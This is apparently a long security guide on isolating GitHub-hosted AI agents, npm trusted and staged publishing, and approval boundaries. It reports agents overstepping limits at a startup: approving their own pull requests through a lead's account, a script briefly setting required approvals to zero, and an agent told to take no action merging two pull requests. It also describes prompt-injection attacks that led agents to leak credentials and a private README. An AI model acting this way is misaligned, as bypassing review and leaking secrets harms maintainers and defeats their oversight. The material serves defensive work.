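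The limits on type and number are the strongest of these checks because they don't depend on what the text means. GitHub acknowledges in the specification that an agent can still write something plausible but inappropriate within its limits, and that a scanner can miss a credential in an unfamiliar format. Proposed code changes are another weak point because the program that prepares a commit holds a GitHub token and works in a folder that the agent can write to. GitHub limits where the program looks for a repository, but a hijacked agent may still be able to direct it to the wrong folder. Owners should list the permitted repositories explicitly and protect the branches that receive the changes.

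Coding agents need compilers, scripts and project files, and many stop working in a bare container, so GitHub lets the agent use the runner's installed programs through a restricted view of the runner's files. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness. According to the architecture document, the view can include the runner's home directory, so earlier steps shouldn't save login credentials there.

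An agent in this system also can't make kinds of writes that its author didn't anticipate, install packages from unlisted sites, or see the results of its writes while it is still running. These limits matter little for triage and review. They matter more for an agent investigating a failing deployment, which may need to query several live services and respond to what it finds.

### Comment and Control, April 2026

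Two disclosures in 2026 show which parts of this design matter most. The security researcher Aonan Guan published the first in April, partly in collaboration with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. He called it "Comment and Control". His account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, covers three agents that ran on GitHub outside Agentic Workflows. Text in a pull request or issue led each of them to reveal credentials:

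| Agent | What leaked | Where it appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Model key and job token | A pull-request comment and the job log | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | Model key | A public issue comment | Accepted the report and paid a reward |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A commit in a pull request | Called it a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions |

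Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker didn't need a server to receive the stolen credentials. The attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials both passed through GitHub. A firewall that blocked every other site wouldn't have helped, because the agents needed GitHub to do their jobs.

Copilot's agent already had such a firewall, along with two other defences. Its program removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, but the agent could still read them from other processes in the same job. A scanner checked each commit for known token formats but missed the credentials because the agent had encoded them. The firewall then allowed the push to GitHub.

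A limit inside the agent's program covers only the routes its programmers anticipated. For example, Anthropic responded by blocking the command Guan used, but he pointed out that the same information was available by other means. Such a limit can also fail if an attacker takes control of the program, while a limit outside the program still applies whatever the program does. Anthropic also said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which puts the responsibility on the projects that use it.

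A project's risk depends on which events trigger its workflows. A stranger could obtain the Claude action's key only from a project that gives secrets to workflows run on pull requests from forks, for example through `pull_request_target`. Workflows triggered by issues, like the one Google's action used, receive secrets by default. The Copilot attack required somebody to assign the stranger's issue to the agent, but the hostile instructions were hidden from view in an HTML comment.

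In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the same hijacked agent should find neither the model key nor a write token in its container, and it cannot push a commit itself. It may still be allowed to propose a public comment, which could include anything else the agent can read.

### GitLost, July 2026

Noma Labs tested that possibility in the second disclosure, which it named GitLost. This is the test mentioned earlier, in which a public issue led an agent with access to an organisation's private repositories to publish a README file from one of them. The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows.

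InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) adds that the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, so the attacker only had to open one and wait for someone to assign it. Noma reports that a small change in wording got past the guardrails GitHub had meant to prevent such a leak.

Most of the design's protections had no forbidden action to block. The GitHub tool server had permission to read the file the agent requested, and the comment the agent then proposed was an allowed type of write. A scanner that looks for tokens would find none in a README.

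Noma says no code change can fix the flaw, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead describes the workflow as misconfigured. Both descriptions are reasonable. No known change to a model guarantees that it will ignore hostile text, but this leak also required a token that could read other private repositories. A job token cannot do that, so the workflow's owner must have supplied a broader one.

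An owner can prevent this kind of leak by ensuring that no run can both read private data and write in public. At harbourlog, the agents can read only one repository, whose contents are already public. A company that needs an agent to search its private code can have the agent post its answers in a private repository. Noma also recommends limiting what agents may disclose in replies to issues, and keeping users' text separate from the agent's instructions. Separating the text may make an attack harder, but a narrower read token prevents the agent from reading the private data at all.

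GitHub's October specification includes a guard against moving private data to public places, and strict mode rejects attempts to turn it off. However, the specification describes the default guard as applying to "private workflows", and the GitLost agent responded to an issue in a public repository, so it is unclear whether the guard would have stopped this leak. Owners should still narrow the read token.

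### GitHub's March 2026 roadmap

In March 2026, GitHub announced several controls that would make these changes easier for projects that don't use Agentic Workflows. Counting from March, its targets were:

| Control | What GitHub planned | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Execution rules | Central rules on who and what may start workflows | Preview between June and September; general release around September |
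| Scoped secrets | Secrets tied to a branch, an environment, a particular workflow or a trusted reusable workflow | Preview between June and September; general release around September |
| Secret management | A separate right to manage secrets, which write access to code would no longer include | General release between June and September |
| Network firewall | Limits on outbound connections from GitHub's own runners | Preview between September and December |

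GitHub announced on 18 June that the execution rules were entering public preview, and they were still in preview in August, according to TechRepublic. Teams can use them now, but GitHub may still change how they work. Before including the other three in a plan, a maintainer should check their current settings and documentation.

Scoped secrets would be the most useful addition for harbourlog. Any workflow on an accepted branch can declare an environment, but a secret tied to one workflow file would not be available to other workflow files on the same branch. GitHub also planned to stop automatically passing a workflow's secrets to the workflows it calls.

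The separate permission to manage secrets matters more to larger teams. Under the permissions GitHub described in March, anyone who could write code could also manage the repository's secrets, so a stolen write token might let a thief replace a deployment key.

GitHub's planned firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the machine could not switch it off. The firewall in Agentic Workflows runs in a container on the same machine and depends on that container's isolation. The planned firewall would also let owners record connections before blocking any, which should make it easier to write a list that doesn't break builds. It would not have stopped Comment and Control, because the stolen credentials left through GitHub.

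### harbourlog after the redesign

The maintainers move both agents to GitHub Agentic Workflows instead of maintaining their own isolation script. The new workflows separate the agent and write jobs in the same way as the example above. The API proxy holds the model key, and only the write jobs receive the apps' private keys. Both agents can contact GitHub and the package registry, and each can read one repository.

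| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials each agent can read | App token, model key, job token and the app's private key | At most a read-only GitHub token |
| Agents a stranger can start | Triage, and the fix agent through it | Triage |
| Credentialed actions the agents can reach without a maintainer | 13 | 0 |
| Credentialed actions they can reach if a maintainer merges their change | 13 | 13 |

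Searching the graph again from the triage agent reaches only a comment and three harmless labels. Searching from the fix agent reaches a new branch, a pull request and the test workflow, which can only read code. Nothing further is reachable unless somebody merges the pull request, and merging it starts a release.

The zero depends on the write job working as intended. The fix app's token can still push to main, which remains unprotected, and only the job's rules prevent that. If a hijacked agent could exploit an error in those rules, it could again take all thirteen actions without a maintainer. harbourlog also still has four standing credentials, of which the publish token is the most dangerous.

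## Granting the right to publish packages

harbourlog's packages are on npm, where a project can arrange its releases in three ways. It can store a publish token for the release job, as harbourlog does now. It can use trusted publishing, in which the job exchanges an identity token for a publish credential that expires within minutes. Or it can add staged publishing, which holds each uploaded version until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, such as a one-time code.

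PyPI, the main registry for Python, also supports trusted publishing, according to npm's *trusted publishers*. The token limits, matching rules and approval queue described below are npm's, so a Python project should check PyPI's rules before copying any settings.

### Stored publish tokens

Anyone who holds a publish token can publish a version of a package from any computer, unless the token's owner has limited it to certain network addresses. Someone who steals the token doesn't need access to the project's code. A token can cover every package its owner can publish, or up to 50 that the owner picks.

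GitHub, which owns npm, has tightened the rules since late 2025. Its *Strengthening npm security* (2025) describes the token lifetimes, and its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) covers the rules on classic tokens and login sessions.

| Credential | How long it works | Second factor needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token | npm revoked them all on 9 December 2025 | – |
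| Login session on a maintainer's computer | 2 hours | Yes |
| Granular token that can publish | 7 days by default, 90 at most | If the account or package requires one, unless the token has the bypass setting |
| Granular token that can only stage | 7 days by default, 90 at most | Not for staging, but a maintainer needs one to approve |

A pipeline's token usually needs the bypass setting because nobody is present to enter a second-factor code. The setting is off by default. When turned on, it overrides any second-factor requirement on the account or the package, according to npm's *about access tokens*.

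Until this summer, a thief could also use such a token to create more tokens or add a maintainer. Those actions now require a person to pass a second-factor check, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub aims to end direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027. After that, the tokens will only work for reading private packages and staging new versions, so harbourlog has a few months to replace its token in any case.

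A stage-only token suits projects that run jobs on their own machines, because npm's trusted publishing doesn't yet support those machines. npm warns against treating the token as a general security boundary, because its holder can still mark versions as deprecated and move distribution tags. The `latest` tag determines which version people install by default. Someone who stole the token could point that tag at an old version with a known flaw without a maintainer's approval.

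### How npm recognises a trusted workflow

To set up trusted publishing, a maintainer enters the repository's owner and name and the release workflow's file name in the package's settings, and can also enter a deployment environment. When a job presents its identity token, npm requires the token's claims to match these entries exactly. npm doesn't check the entries when the maintainer saves them, so a typo shows up only when a release fails.

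When no publishing token is stored, a thief can't steal one from the repository's secrets, but someone who controls the release job can still publish. TanStack's attacker extracted and reused an identity token, so npm's claim that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused" is too strong.

The required entries also leave out the branch. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to publish malware in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages without touching the main branch, according to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. The attacker pushed a temporary branch with a new workflow file to each repository, as Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains. The file had the same name as the real release workflow, so npm accepted its identity token.

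The optional environment entry closes this path. harbourlog already has an environment called `release`, which accepts only jobs from main. The maintainers enter these values for each package:

```
Organization or user   harbourlog
Repository             harbourlog
Workflow filename      release.yml
Environment name       release
Allowed actions        npm stage publish only
```

A workflow on the fix agent's branch could declare the `release` environment, but GitHub would not run the job. If the workflow left the environment out, npm would reject its identity token. Editing the workflow file can't change the branch rule, which is in the repository's settings. A project that releases from version tags instead of main needs a similar rule for those tags and a limit on who can create them.

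A stored publishing token still works after trusted publishing is set up. The maintainers therefore choose "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens" in each package's settings, then revoke the stored token. They can still publish by hand with a second factor, according to npm's *Requiring 2FA for package publishing and settings modification*.

Anyone checking an existing project should read every trusted publisher listed for each package, since a package can have up to ten. Trusted publishers created before 20 May 2026 allow direct publishing. Those created since 3 September allow only staging unless the maintainer chose otherwise. If one workflow calls another to publish, npm checks the calling workflow's file name, so other jobs in that file may also be able to publish.

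None of these entries stops someone who can change the workflow on main.

### GHAPPIER, September 2026

For 105 minutes on 9 September 2026, an attacker used the maintainer account of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an npm package containing a tool server for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reported the findings of CloudSEK, a security company that reconstructed the attack.

The attacker could already push to main. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got this access, but suspects malware on a developer's machine. The attacker changed three lines of the release workflow so that any push to main would start it, then fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish with nobody present. The first malicious version, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation. The second, 0.2.21, stayed the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. It contained GHAPPIER, malware that gave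 its operator remote control of a machine. The malware ran when somebody started the tool server, not when the package was installed.

CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm. The package's settings allowed its release workflow to publish, and anyone who could push to main could edit and trigger that workflow, so anyone with push access could publish the package. The harbourlog environment rule would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's workflow ran on main.

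CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes a release workflow's triggers. In this case the maintainer would have had only 14 minutes to respond, unless the alert also blocked the release.

### What provenance attests

Version 0.2.21 also carried valid provenance, a signed record of which repository, workflow and commit a package came from. npm creates this record automatically when a public package is published from a public repository through trusted publishing on GitHub or GitLab. This version's record was accurate and named the attacker's commit. CloudSEK notes that provenance doesn't show whether the source code is trustworthy.

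The same thing happened on a larger scale in August. According to SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. The attacker pushed malicious code to the main branch and released it with valid provenance. The malware then collected publishing tokens from the machines that installed it and spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

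Provenance is more useful against a stolen publish token. If a thief uploads a version from a private computer, that version lacks the project's usual provenance record, and users who check for the record can refuse the version. Investigators can also use the record to find which commit to examine. It does not show that a maintainer read the commit or that the workflow's publishing step ran. TanStack's attacker bypassed that step, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records.

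### The abandoned-name flaw, October 2026

npm also used to match repositories by name alone. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository and left the package's settings unchanged, anyone could register the old name, add a workflow with the right file name and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security tested this on their own packages, and Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes the result. The attacker needed no stolen credential, and the release carried valid provenance from the attacker's repository, which had the maintainer's old name.

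Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. GitHub retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, and Bloom says it excluded those from its count. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

GitHub's identity tokens already contained permanent numbers for the owner and the repository, but npm did not check them. In April, GitHub had announced a fix for the same weakness in the token subjects that cloud providers check. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six further messages.

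On 2 October GitHub announced a fix. A new trusted publisher now expires unless the project publishes with it within two days, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement to Help Net Security does not make clear whether the fix also covers trusted publishers already in use. Maintainers with older settings should run `npm trust list` and confirm that they still own every repository it shows. Deleting and recreating an entry should give it the new protection after the next release.

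Because of the deadline, all twelve harbourlog packages need a release within two days of setup. The maintainers can configure them together, using the feature announced in GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), but they should wait until they have a release ready.

### How staged publishing works

GitHub made staged publishing generally available in May 2026, about six weeks before Best (2026), in *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, described moving his library nuqs to it. A release goes through these steps:

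1. The release job runs `npm stage publish`, which uploads the finished package to a queue. This needs no second factor, and nobody can install the version yet.
2. npm emails the maintainer that a version is waiting.
3. The maintainer inspects the version on npm's website, or downloads the package and examines its files.
4. She approves or rejects it with her second factor. Approval makes the version public.

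The release job can't complete the fourth step because npm does not accept an identity token for approval. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), the purpose is to require a person to be present for every release, including those that start in a pipeline.

This would have stopped the malicious Red Hat, TanStack and GHAPPIER releases at the queue if the packages did not allow direct publishing and the attackers lacked a maintainer's npm login and second factor. An attacker using a workflow or a stolen pipeline credential could only have added versions to the queue, and the maintainer would have received an email about a release she had not started.

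The trusted publisher must allow only staging. If it also allows direct publishing, an attacker who can edit the workflow can replace `npm stage publish` with `npm publish` and skip the staging queue. A stage-only trusted publisher is also safer than a stage-only token because the publisher can't move distribution tags unless a maintainer separately allows it.

### Approving a bad release

Staging fails if the maintainer approves a malicious version. She is most likely to do so when the attacker's change is part of a release she expected, because then the email gives no warning. harbourlog's fix agent could cause this without breaking any rule. It could open a pull request containing the attacker's change, which the maintainer might merge after a quick look and later publish by approving the staged packages without opening them.

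Best checks a staged version by rebuilding the package on his own computer from the commit he means to release. He compares the hash of his build, a short value computed from the file's contents, with the one npm recorded. If the two match, nobody altered the package in the pipeline. This would expose malware that an attacker added during the build, as happened at TanStack, but not malicious code that was already in the commit, because his own build would contain it too. So he still has to know what changed since the last release.

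A stolen second factor defeats staging more directly. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) describes how attackers took over chalk, a popular npm library, by sending its maintainer a fake email that got him to give up his login and a one-time code. With both, an attacker could approve a staged version, or bypass the queue and publish by hand. Best plans to buy a hardware key to hold his second factor.

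The same concern applies to an agent on a maintainer's computer. It may find her npm session, which lasts two hours, but npm still requires a second factor to publish. If a program on that computer generates her one-time codes, an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to get those too. She should keep the second factor on a separate device.

### What staging costs

Best's previous tool handled a whole release in one run, from the version number to the announcement. He had to split the release into a workflow that drafts it, a manual check, and a second workflow that runs after he publishes the release notes. He first considered having one workflow wait for approval, but a staged version never expires, and one of his had waited a month. An urgent security fix would also have to wait until someone with a second factor was available.

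Approving every version by hand would be a greater burden for people who maintain many packages. In *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions*, Bahmutov writes that he has over 400 and that his releases have to be automatic. He was writing before staging existed and objecting to publishing by hand, but manual approval would cause him some of the same trouble.

According to npm's *staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve a batch of up to 100 versions with one second-factor check, although npm is still introducing the feature and some accounts don't have it. harbourlog's twelve packages fit in one batch, but the release script has to run the staging command separately for each package because the command does not handle repositories that contain several packages.

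Approving twelve packages with one check also makes it easier to approve a version without reading it. harbourlog currently stages all twelve after every merge. Its maintainers could leave most of those versions in the queue and publish one set a week, which would give them a reason to read each set properly.

### Delays, second factors or signatures

Staging is one of several protections that GitHub introduced in 2026, and developers disagree about whether GitHub chose the right ones. Two others are delays. If someone changes the email address of an important npm account or uses a recovery code, the account can't publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to the packages a project uses, now waits until a new version is three days old before proposing it, unless it is a security fix.

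InfoQ collected the arguments from a discussion on Hacker News. One commenter, datakan, called 72 hours far too short, because maintainers travel and attackers often choose Fridays. Another, lrvick, thought the length hardly mattered. He said he had once bought the expired email domain of an npm package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the author's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. An author who has lost his email address won't see a warning, however long the period is.

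lrvick wanted author signing instead. Each author would sign releases with a personal key, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s, and users' machines would refuse anything without the right signature. He said npm had rejected proposals for this for a decade, even as an option. acdha answered that signatures aren't what keeps Linux distributions safer. In his view, they are safer because fewer people can release updates and because the updates arrive after a delay. He added that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages along with everything else.

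acdha's objection holds if the signing key is in the pipeline. If the author keeps it on a separate device and signs each release personally, an attacker who controls only the pipeline cannot produce a valid signature. Staged publishing gives similar protection, since it also requires an action that the pipeline can't perform. Signing would protect users in one further case, an attack on npm itself, because their machines could check the signature without trusting the registry. Neither protects them from an author who signs or approves without looking.

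The evidence for delaying updates is better than that debate suggests. GHAPPIER's release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, a researcher noticed the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, and Cline replaced its bad version in about eight hours. A project that waited three days to update would have avoided all three. Another commenter, insanitybit, pointed out that a delay gives security scanners time to work and doesn't depend on recognising a particular kind of malware. The delay matters more as agents install packages without anyone reviewing them. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's.

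However, harbourlog's maintainers cannot control a delay on the user's side. They can decide only how a version becomes public, and staging is the strongest option npm currently offers for that. Like trusted publishing, staging is still optional.

### harbourlog's twelve packages

The maintainers set up trusted publishing with staging for all twelve packages and revoke the stored token. They run the tests in a separate job, so only the staging and website jobs can request identity tokens. The staging job can't use the cloud role, which requires the `website` environment, and the website job can't publish, because npm requires the `release` environment.

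| | Stored token | Trusted publishing | Trusted publishing with staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials left in the project | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Who can make a version public | Anyone with the token, and anyone who can change main | Anyone who can change main | A maintainer with her second factor |
| How long a stolen publishing credential works | Up to 90 days | Minutes | Minutes, and only for staging |
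| Packages an attacker can publish from a hijacked release job | 12 | 12 | 0, though all 12 can enter the queue |
| Packages an attacker can publish with a maintainer's npm login and second factor | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Credentialed actions that follow a merge with no further approval | 13 | 13 | 1 |

In the first two arrangements, a maintainer can also publish by hand with her second factor. Trusted publishing alone does not change the number of packages at risk, but it stops a thief from keeping access after the release job ends. With staging, code on main no longer reaches the twelve packages automatically.

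The website update is the only remaining action that uses credentials, and it still runs after every merge. The main branch remains unprotected, so an error in the fix agent's write job could let a hijacked agent change the website and add twelve packages to the queue without a maintainer's review.

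## Placing approvals where review turns into credentialed action

A harbourlog maintainer merges a pull request after reading some code and deciding that it is good. The merge also replaces the website and puts twelve packages in npm's queue. npm requires a second approval before it publishes the packages, but the website is replaced without one.

An approval boundary stops a credentialed action until an authorised person approves it. To place these boundaries well, the maintainers need to know which of their everyday acts already start credentialed actions and how much attention a person is likely to give each approval decision.

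### Ordinary acts with larger consequences

These acts can be found by searching the graph backwards from a credentialed action and stopping at the first act that only a person can perform. A forward search from that act then finds everything the person approves by performing it, whether or not she realizes this.

| Act | What the person probably thinks she is approving | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
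| Merging a pull request | Some changes to the code | At harbourlog, a website update and twelve staged packages |
| Applying a label | A category for the issue | `agent-fix` starts an agent that reads the whole issue, including text GitHub's page hides |
| Commenting a command | One small request | An agent edits and pushes code |
| Approving a workflow run | A run of the tests | A stranger's code runs with whatever tokens and secrets the workflow provides |
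| Creating a tag | A name for a commit | A release, in projects that release from tags |

Comments and labels are easy to misjudge because people also use them to talk to each other. In 2025, GitHub reduced this risk for Copilot, its hosted coding agent, by having it act on a pull-request comment only if someone with write access mentions `@copilot` in it (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent*, 2025). Reviewers can leave other comments without starting the agent.

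A reviewer may also approve a change on a condition that the platform doesn't enforce. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes three engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup, who do most of their work through Claude Code. One of them approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead of approving.

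### Five tests for an approval boundary

An approval reliably limits an agent only if it passes five tests:

1. The approver is neither the person who requested the action nor the agent.
2. The decision applies to one exact commit or built package.
3. The approver can see what will happen as a result.
4. The job cannot obtain the credential before the approval.
5. Any later change voids the approval.

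The startup's records show how an approval can fail the first test without anyone noticing. Manji, the technical lead, ran many agent sessions through one personal GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, every merge into main needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges, not counting a dependency bot's, met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account.

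Manji made the decision behind some of those approvals and the agent made it for the others, but nobody recorded which were which. Counting all 71 merges as missing human decisions would therefore overstate the number, but no auditor could establish that a person decided on any of the merges.

The agents could also change the rule, because the lead's account had administrator rights. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Agents made every rule change that Manji found in the session transcripts. Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

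Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people on a list. The list is necessary because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. harbourlog's fix app has that permission. The startup has not yet tried either measure.

The same records show why the second and fifth tests matter. On 14 October an agent merged a chain of seven pull requests in 58 seconds, each into the branch of the one below it. An engineer had approved all seven, but each merge changed the code of the next pull request, so six were merged on approvals of older versions, before their tests had started. GitHub allowed this because the repository's rules covered only main and the production branch. When the combined change reached main, GitHub dismissed the old approval and the engineer had to approve again.

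Voiding approvals when a new commit arrives can make reviewers approve the same changes twice. In under three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at the startup, 29 of them after a commit that only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer said that re-approving an unchanged diff took "close to zero effort", so such approvals add little protection.

### How GitHub's controls perform

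GitHub offers several controls that could serve as approval boundaries. The table shows how each does on the five tests.

| Control | Independent approver | Exact version | Consequences shown | Credential withheld | Later changes void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required code review | Partly: authors cannot approve their own changes, but an agent may use another person's account | Yes, the approval names a commit | No, only the code | Only if the credential accepts no other branch | If the owner turns this on |
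| Owner review of workflow files | Yes, if the list names only people and agents cannot use their accounts | Yes | Partly: the workflow file shows what will run | As above | As above |
| Deployment environment with reviewers | If the owner prevents self-review | One run of one commit | Partly: the reviewer sees the environment's name | Yes | Yes, a new run needs a new approval |
| Run approval for outside contributors | Yes, unless an agent's token can approve runs | One run | No | Yes | Yes, while the contributor still needs approval |
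| Run approval for GitHub's hosted agent | Partly: the person who gave it the task may be the one who approves | One run | No | Yes | Yes, unless an administrator has turned approval off |
| Hold on a suspicious run | Unclear: GitHub requires only write access | One run | No | Yes, for runs that GitHub flags | Only if GitHub flags the next run too |

Their defaults differ as well:

| Control | Default | Who can approve or bypass it |
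|---|---|---|
| Code review and owner review | Off | Administrators can bypass it unless the rule forbids this |
| Environment reviewers | Off | Administrators can bypass them unless the owner forbids this |
| Run approval for outside contributors | On for first-time contributors | Anyone with write access, or a token that can write to Actions |
| Run approval for GitHub's hosted agent | On | The same people and tokens; an administrator can turn it off |
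| Hold on a suspicious run | On for public repositories | Anyone with write access, in a logged-in web session |

Required code review suits most projects as a first boundary, but an owner has to close two gaps. First, a branch rule doesn't bind administrators until somebody selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings", as Spectral's *Ensure branch protection rules are enforced for administrators* points out. Second, an approval from Copilot can now count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This is off by default, and an administrator who turns it on can limit it to certain file paths. Since August, Copilot has also been able to review pull requests that bots wrote, including those by GitHub's own agent (GitHub, 2026). An owner who wants a person to read every change should leave Copilot's approvals off.

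Owner review uses a file called CODEOWNERS, which assigns people to parts of the repository. A branch rule can require one of them to approve any change to those parts. The file should cover the workflow files, the scripts they run, and CODEOWNERS itself. Owner review protects only branches with the rule, so access to secrets still needs to be limited by branch.

A deployment environment does best on the fourth test. According to GitHub, a job can use the environment's secrets only after a reviewer approves it. An owner can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve. That person may be the one who started the run, unless the owner selects the option to prevent this, which GitHub introduced in *Actions* (2023). By default, administrators can skip the review. GitHub (2023) added this bypass for emergencies and now lets owners disallow it.

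On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available in public repositories but not private ones, according to *Reviewing deployments*.

An approved job may also run code that nobody reviewed, for example if it loads a ready-made action whose author has since changed it. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) announced a section for workflow files that pins every such dependency, including indirect ones, to an exact commit. An update would then appear as a change in a pull request.

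Run approval protects a project from unreviewed code in pull requests. GitHub (2021) made it the default for first-time contributors. It works less well against an agent inside the project, because a token with `actions: write` permission can approve a waiting run through the API (GitHub, 2025). An agent holding such a token could approve its own runs. None of harbourlog's tokens has this permission.

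GitHub treats its hosted agent as an outside contributor, so the agent's workflows also wait for a person's approval. Since March, repository administrators have been able to skip this step to get test results sooner, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Skipping it is reasonable if the workflows only read code and hold no secrets. Otherwise, the agent's unreviewed code may run with access to a credential.

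GitHub (2026) introduced the holds on suspicious runs in July 2026, after attackers used stolen credentials to push workflows that collected more credentials. Approval requires a logged-in web session, so a stolen token isn't enough, but an agent that controls a maintainer's browser might be able to give it. TechRepublic notes that GitHub has not published how it detects these runs or how often it is wrong. A maintainer can treat a hold as a useful warning but cannot rely on one appearing. Before approving a run, she should check who started it, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests and what it downloads.

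### How closely people look

All these controls depend on the approver paying attention. The best-measured approvals are the prompts a coding agent shows before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

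A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a maintainer might be more careful with her own project. The drop is still worrying because most of those conditions stayed the same throughout the session.

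Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow each command. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read, which makes it harder for the agent or an attacker to persuade it. In the study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers caught only six of the dangerous commands it missed, so asking them as well would have added almost nothing.

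The March tests were harder for the automated approver. They included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic found that the approver let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The approver also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the branch's history.

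Code review is under similar strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

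| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With a human approval and no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the reversal rate can miss defects and incidents. It would also miss a malicious change that nobody noticed. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

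Studies of public code disagree about whether agents' changes receive less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% before agents arrived.

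*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, within the same repositories, agents were the only reviewers on 58% of reviewed pull requests written by agents and 53% of reviewed pull requests written by people. In these projects, automated review seems to have displaced human review regardless of who wrote the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.

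Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. That analysis covers only changes that somebody discussed, so both findings can be true. Reviewers may examine a smaller share of changes but work harder on the ones they do examine.

Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an independent reviewer. If a developer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, her review is independent if the agent is considered the author, but not if the agent is considered her tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that independent review has become more common under the first definition and has sharply declined under the second. The second is safer for limiting an agent's authority, because the first lets a developer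 approve a change that she requested and may want finished.

### A day with 50 prompts or 2 releases

Suppose a maintainer has 50 minutes a day for approvals, and the day's work contains one harmful action. She could spend one minute on each of 50 command approvals or 25 minutes on each of 2 release decisions.

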